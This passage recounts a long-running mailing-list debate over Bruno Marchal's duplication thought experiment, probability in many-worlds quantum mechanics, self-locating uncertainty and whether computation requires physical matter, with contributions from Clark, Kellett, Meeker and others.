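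Meeker also raised the basis problem. A quantum state can be mathematically divided into parts in more than one way, and a state that is definite on one division is a superposition on another. Physicists therefore have to explain why observers find themselves in branches where an instrument's needle points in one direction, and Meeker thought they had only partial answers. Marchal replied that human brains work like classical computers, which can register only definite results. Meeker objected that Marchal couldn't use facts about brains in this way if he wanted to derive physics from computation.

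Marchal's machine doesn't raise this problem, because anyone can count the men who step out of the boxes. If anything, this makes copying the simpler case, and a person who accepts branches has already accepted something harder to define than a copied man.

### Sean Carroll and the closed box

Both sides claimed that the physicist Sean Carroll, who supports many-worlds, agreed with them. Resch began *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA* with an interview in which Carroll discussed Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows the exact state of the universe and can calculate its entire past and future. Carroll said the demon is still possible if many-worlds is true, but it would predict all the branches. He said a person inside them would still experience apparently random events, so "you can't predict what will happen to you". Resch called this the essence of step 3.

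Clark relied on Carroll's book *Something Deeply Hidden*, published that month. He said that Carroll discusses in considerable detail what "you" could mean when there are several copies of you, and that Marchal had never done so.

The interview doesn't settle the dispute, because Carroll was talking about branches, not copying machines. Clark had never denied that an observer in many-worlds can't predict what he will see, so Resch was citing a good authority for something Clark already accepted. And if Carroll defines "you" before saying that you can't predict your future, he has done what Clark was asking Marchal to do.

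Carroll and the philosopher Charles Sebens have developed a more useful idea here, self-locating uncertainty. It means not knowing which of several existing copies one is, or which branch one is in, even when one knows all the facts about the whole. Suppose a detector has recorded the spin of an electron, but the physicist still has his eyes shut. The universe has already branched, with a physicist in each branch. Each physicist can know everything about the wave function and still not know whether his own detector shows "up" or "down".

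The same is true of Marchal's traveller after the machines have rebuilt him and before he opens the door. If somebody asks the man in the Washington box which city he is in, only he hears the question, and by "I" he means himself and not his double. The right answer is "Washington", which he can check by opening the door. This question passes both tests that Marchal's Helsinki question failed, because it is clear whom it addresses and what he should have said.

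Clark could reply that a mind does not fork until it detects a change, a point he said was also in Carroll's book. It follows that there is still only one mind while the two boxes are exactly alike. In Clark's view, the Helsinki man became the Washington man because he saw Washington, so nobody ever had to be assigned to one city or the other.

Even if Clark is right about minds, a slight difference between the boxes avoids this. Suppose the box in Washington is one degree warmer than the box in Moscow. The traveller knew this when he left, but he is bad at judging temperatures. One man feels slightly warmer than the other, so by Clark's rule there are two minds. Each mind is in one city and knows everything about the arrangement, but doesn't know which city is outside.

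This doubt begins only after the duplication, as Peck had noticed in 2013, and Marchal's question was about what the traveller can predict in Helsinki. Self-locating uncertainty does not show that the traveller is ignorant of anything before he pushes the button. But the physicist is in the same position before he measures the spin. He knows that both results will occur, and there is not yet a second physicist he could be confused with. A many-worlds supporter therefore needs some further reason to treat the man in Helsinki differently from the physicist at that moment, and the two differences that Clark described appear only on the following day.

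## Did others side with Clark, and how was the exchange left?

In the spring of 2019, Marchal told Clark that nobody else had a problem with step 3, and told the list that fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds usually got it right. That September, in *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA*, he added that nobody on the list had understood Clark's arguments. But one member had already said that Clark was right, and another had rejected Marchal's conclusion for his own reasons. In February 2021, Marchal wrote that "a minority (I think)" of the list reasoned from the third-person description instead of the first-person one, the mistake he had always attributed to Clark.

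### Certain of both outcomes

In Resch's October 2013 thread, a member posting as LizR objected to his claim that an observer who knew the entire wave function still couldn't predict her next experience. LizR thought the observer technically could, by predicting that she would have all the available experiences. In LizR's view, each copy would feel afterwards that something random had happened, but only because people assume there is the same single observer before and after. Resch replied that this was the third-person view, but LizR didn't see how his account differed from hers.

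Chris Peck went further. He said that a "genuine 'comp practitioner'", someone who really believes she will survive as both copies, would give each outcome a probability of one, because she knows that both will happen, that she will become both observers, and that there is nothing else to know. Peck thought people feel unsure only because they imagine a "real me" who will follow one path and not the other.

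Peck's position differs from Clark's. Clark called Marchal's question gibberish, whereas Peck thought it had an answer. Clark also said he didn't know what he would see next, but Peck's practitioner does know.

Resch answered that "chris peck" is a label for a whole class of experiencers. Chris Peck may experience every outcome, he said, but each member of the class experiences only one. He also referred Peck to Everett's remarks. Peck asked whether Resch was going to show him an error of reasoning or "point to a dead physicist". Peck then cited a section of a paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves on probability in many-worlds.

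Greaves argues that a person can't be uncertain unless there is something for her to be uncertain about. A physicist who knows that she will split, and knows what each of her successors will see, isn't missing any fact. She should expect with certainty to see "up" and also to see "down", though not both together. Because she has no ignorance for the quantum weights to measure, Greaves treats them as a measure of how much the physicist should care about each successor when making a decision. If a bet pays her in the "up" branches and costs her money in the "down" branches, she compares the winners' gains with the losers' losses, counting each in proportion to the weight of its branch.

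This is a good reply to Anciaux's objection that Peck's practitioner ignores the unequal measures of different futures, because the practitioner can be certain of every future and still give more weight to some. It also deals with Resch's point about the label, since Greaves agrees that no successor sees both results.

Resch told Peck that he had at least seen how duplication can make things look random, and that this was enough to continue to step 4. Resch may have been right about step 4, since someone who is certain of seeing both cities will still be certain of it if one reconstruction is late. Step 7 is harder, because some continuations of a person may see a dropped pen fall while others see it rise. Being certain of both outcomes is not a useful prediction about the pen, and neither is being uncertain which will happen, so Marchal needs weights for the outcomes whether or not Peck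 is right. Greaves can take her weights from quantum mechanics, but Marchal has to derive his from computation.

### Partial agreement

Meeker agreed with Clark that phrases such as "the AI" become ambiguous when there are duplicates, and credited him with pointing this out. When Resch described his forking computer program, Meeker said it was still unclear what "the AI" referred to. In his view, "a person" is a useful model as long as nobody is duplicated, and it fails in the same way whether the duplication is Everett's or Marchal's. Resch asked what model people should use instead in a world with mind uploading and copying machines.

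Meeker did not accept that this made step 3 silly. Two weeks earlier he had told Clark that the uncertainty was the same in the teleporter as in many-worlds.

David Nyman had tried to accommodate both sides in July 2012, in a reply to Marchal's proof by contradiction. He found Clark's description of the situation after copying "perfectly reasonable" and true of the objective facts, but he thought it stopped making sense from the point of view of a single experience. To explain this, he used an idea he credited to Hoyle, in which only one subject exists and has everyone's conscious moments, one at a time and in random order. Each moment contains its own memories, so from within it seems to belong to one person's continuous history.

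Nyman's picture gives "which city will I see next?" a clear meaning, because the single subject is in one place at a time. But it does so by adding a random process that nobody can find among the facts about the machines. In the message Nyman was answering, Marchal had insisted that he did not assume indeterminacy, but it is an explicit assumption of Nyman's picture. Four years later, another member argued that Marchal was relying on something similar without admitting it.

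### A quarter, a third or one

Bruce Kellett responded to Marchal's "holiday exercise" of July 2016. In that exercise, only the Moscow copy is duplicated again, to Sydney and Beijing, and the chance of ending up in Sydney seems to be either a quarter or a third.

Both answers have a problem. If the chance of ending up in Sydney is one third, so is the chance of Beijing, which gives the traveller a two-thirds chance of going through Moscow. Without the planned second duplication, that chance would be one half. By the same reasoning, if the Moscow machine were going to make a million copies next year, he should be almost sure today that he will see Moscow this afternoon, which is hard to believe.

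A quarter avoids this, but it gives Washington twice the chance of Sydney only because of the order in which the machines work. If the man in Moscow is duplicated again before he wakes up, three men open three doors, and none can tell whether one machine made three copies or two machines made two each. By the reasoning of step 4, a stop in Moscow that the traveller doesn't notice should not affect what he expects.

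Betting doesn't settle the matter. If a hundred men leave Helsinki, there will be three hundred at the end, a hundred of them in Sydney. If each of the three hundred has to settle his own one-dollar bet on Sydney, a fair price is a third of a dollar. But if the machine can't copy money, and a man's two copies split what he was carrying equally each time he is duplicated, a quarter of the money will end up in Sydney. Choosing between the two schemes requires first deciding whether a man who is copied twice should count for more than a man who is copied once.

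Kellett rejected both numbers. He wrote that the traveller, whom he called John Clark, starts in Helsinki with probability one and afterwards is in Washington, Sydney and Beijing, each with probability one. He thought any other answer assumed "one true JC" who passes through the machines and can end up in only one place. Kellett called this dualism, because nothing physical distinguishes the true John Clark from the other two. He added that the easiest way out was to say the man from Helsinki does not survive, in which case his chance of seeing Sydney is zero. But he agreed with Clark that the Helsinki man will see three cities, and concluded that "John Clark has been right all along."

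Marchal told him to try convincing the man in Beijing, or the one who had stayed in Washington, that the probability of ending up in Sydney had been one. He said that the probabilities concerned "relative first person experiences" and that computationalism guaranteed only one outcome. Kellett called this nonsense, since the set-up guarantees all three outcomes.

Kellett wrote that Marchal preferred the answer 1/3. But in the replies Kellett quoted, Marchal defended neither fraction and argued only that the answer could not be 1.

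Kellett's three probabilities add up to three, which shows that he was giving, for each city, the probability that somebody who counts as John Clark will be there, rather than dividing one chance among rival outcomes. The outside observer would write the same answer in her diary, and Marchal had always accepted it, but the traveller can't use it to decide how to bet or what to pack.

The charge of dualism is fair if the probability is supposed to be the chance that the real John Clark goes to Sydney, but it doesn't apply to every use of a number below one. After the copying, a man in a closed box can assign each city a probability of one third without believing in a soul, because he is one of three men and doesn't yet know which. Greaves's weights don't require a true self either. But Marchal wanted a number that described what the man in Helsinki would experience, and he didn't say what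 would make a particular number correct.

### Kellett's quantum version

Kellett also described a version of the exercise that a laboratory could carry out. A physicist prepares atoms with their spins pointing sideways and sends them through a magnet that sorts them into "up" and "down". She sends the "up" atoms through a second magnet, which sorts them into "left" and "right". "Down" corresponds to Washington, and "left" and "right" to Sydney and Beijing. After many runs, about half the atoms end up in "down", a quarter in "left" and a quarter in "right".

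Multiplying the chances at each stage gives these numbers, so the answer for atoms is a quarter. This doesn't show that the answer is also a quarter for people, because the weights come from quantum mechanics and Marchal's machines have no such weights.

Kellett instead saw probability as a problem for many-worlds. If the theory is true, every run produces one branch for each result, so by his reasoning each result has a probability of one. The theory then can't explain why physicists find "left" only a quarter of the time. Kellett is more consistent than Clark here because he treats people and branches alike, but Clark could not accept Kellett's whole argument without giving up probability in many-worlds.

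### Recent work on copied observers

In *Thinking twice inside the box*, a set of slides on his work with Caroline Jones, Markus Müller considers a case with nearly the same structure. A machine makes many copies of a woman called Freya, and a fair coin toss for each sleeping copy decides whether she is duplicated again (heads) or not (tails). About twice as many Freyas will wake up after heads as after tails, so a Freya who wants to win her bets should give tails a chance of one third. An observer outside one of the laboratories should give it one half, although he knows exactly as much as she does. Tails corresponds to Washington in Marchal's exercise, for which one third and one half are the rival answers.

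The third depends on giving every copy equal weight. According to *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), such a rule is added to physics rather than derived from it. Equal weights also seem less natural if there are infinitely many copies, each slightly less like the original than the one before, and Marchal's step 7 involves infinitely many copies. In later slides on *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller argues that a statement about "Freya" after the duplication is ambiguous without an account of what makes somebody Freya, as Clark had been saying for years. However, *Realism about the external world* (2026) defends the view that a person about to be copied is asking a sensible question, even though current physics can't answer it.

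### Does computation need matter?

By the time Marchal set his exercise, he and Clark had a second disagreement. In May 2016, Clark (2016) argued in *Aristotle the Nitwit* that every computation anybody has observed used matter that obeys the laws of physics. Marchal replied that computations exist in arithmetic, and that any textbook on the theory of computation shows this. Clark answered that the textbooks were made of matter too.

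Marchal accepted that computers are physical objects but denied primary matter, meaning matter that has to be assumed because nothing simpler explains it. He wrote that people need matter to have physical brains and computers, but that if mechanism is true, this matter is an appearance that a theory must derive from computations. Clark said he had explained many times that it made no difference whether matter was primary, because a calculation needs it either way. When Meeker suggested that Marchal agreed with that much, Clark said it was news to him, and that Marchal could have spared them many messages by saying so years earlier.

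Clark also asked how computations without matter could pick out the correct answers from the infinitely many wrong ones. Marchal said this was like asking the man in Washington why he was in Washington and not in Moscow. Clark replied that the Washington question would be stupid and his was not. Meeker gave a clearer answer a few days later. He said that a machine that starts with 2 and 2 and prints 5 has correctly carried out some program other than addition, and is wrong only for somebody who wanted the sum.

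By then each man was blaming the other for the lack of progress. Marchal wrote that there was no hope for the discussion as long as Clark was stuck at step 3, and Clark repeated the sentence back to him, replacing "stuck" with "unable to fix your blunder".

In September 2019 Marchal predicted that even if Clark got past step 3, he would have trouble with step 7, because Clark believed that a computation is real only when something physical carries it out. Marchal said that this contradicted a century of computer science. But Marchal does not remove the physical universe until step 8, so Clark could accept step 7, if he thought the universe was big enough, and object to step 8. Marchal probably named step 7 because he thought the first seven steps were nearly sufficient. In 2016 he had described the argument of step 8 as a precaution against hair-splitting.

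The appeal to computer science is also weaker than it sounds. Computer scientists define computation without mentioning matter, but that definition doesn't settle whether a computation that nothing carries out could be anyone's experience.

Resch asked Clark whether an equation in whole numbers could describe how Clark's brain changes over time, and whether the brain states among its solutions would belong to a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. Clark allowed that such an equation might exist, but said there would be no zombie because nothing exists inside an arithmetical computation. He defined existing things as things that can do something. His test for a real computation was whether the computer needed a battery or a power outlet. Resch replied that the laws of physics produce the right results without being plugged into anything,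 so he didn't see why the laws of arithmetic couldn't. Meeker was unconvinced by the larger project, and said the derivation of physics from arithmetic was so far "hand waving aspiration".

### Marchal's break from the list

It is not clear when Marchal and Clark last answered each other directly. They were still replying to each other in late September 2019, in the thread about Carroll, and neither had changed his position. Clark told Marchal to read Carroll's book before they talked. On 24 September, Marchal answered that several people had long been telling Clark that many-worlds depends on first-person indeterminacy. In another post that day, he said that some people cannot change their minds. Resch had joked that there was no hurry, since Clark was having himself frozen and the debate could go on for another 10¹⁰⁰ years.

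Others continued the argument. In September 2020, Meeker (2020), in *Probability in Everettian QM*, recommended a conversation between Carroll and the philosopher David Albert. He said it resembled Clark and Marchal's exchange, with the same thought experiments, "but more civil". Kellett felt he had made Albert's points many times himself. In February 2021, Kellett was still saying that "which branch will I end up on?" assumes a dualist self, and Marchal was still answering with the two copies in Washington and Moscow.

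In April 2024, LizR asked for news of Marchal, who she said had last contributed a couple of years earlier. She posted in *Amoeba's Secret openly available under CC-BY license*, a thread Russell Standish (2023) had started when he released the English translation of Marchal's book. Standish said Marchal had replied to him about the release. He also passed on a report from Kim Jones, who had visited Marchal in 2022, that Marchal was well and taking a break from the list. Standish gave no reason for the break.

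Clark stayed, and other members knew what to expect from him. In August 2022, in *Why Does the Universe Exist?*, a member called Telmo quoted the claim that computation can be defined without reference to a physical computer, and added that Clark would not like it.

In September 2024, Alan Grayson wrote in Standish's thread that Marchal's book had made him more open to the idea that arithmetic is at the core of reality. Clark objected that mathematics is only the language of physics, and that nobody can get milk out of the word "cow". He argued that a real billiard ball is far more complicated than a perfect sphere, so the sphere must be the approximation. Standish replied that this wasn't Marchal's idea, and restated the link between the dovetailer and physics. Clark answered that software can't do anything by itself, which is why there is a semiconductor industry.

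A few days later, in the same thread, Stathis Papaioannou argued that even an omniscient being could not tell an observer which branch she will end up in. This is Marchal's proof by contradiction with branches in place of cities. Kellett replied that unpredictability is not the same as probability. He said he could set up an experiment in which one result has a probability of 0.7 and confirm that figure by repeating the experiment, but if both branches always occur, each result should have a probability of one.
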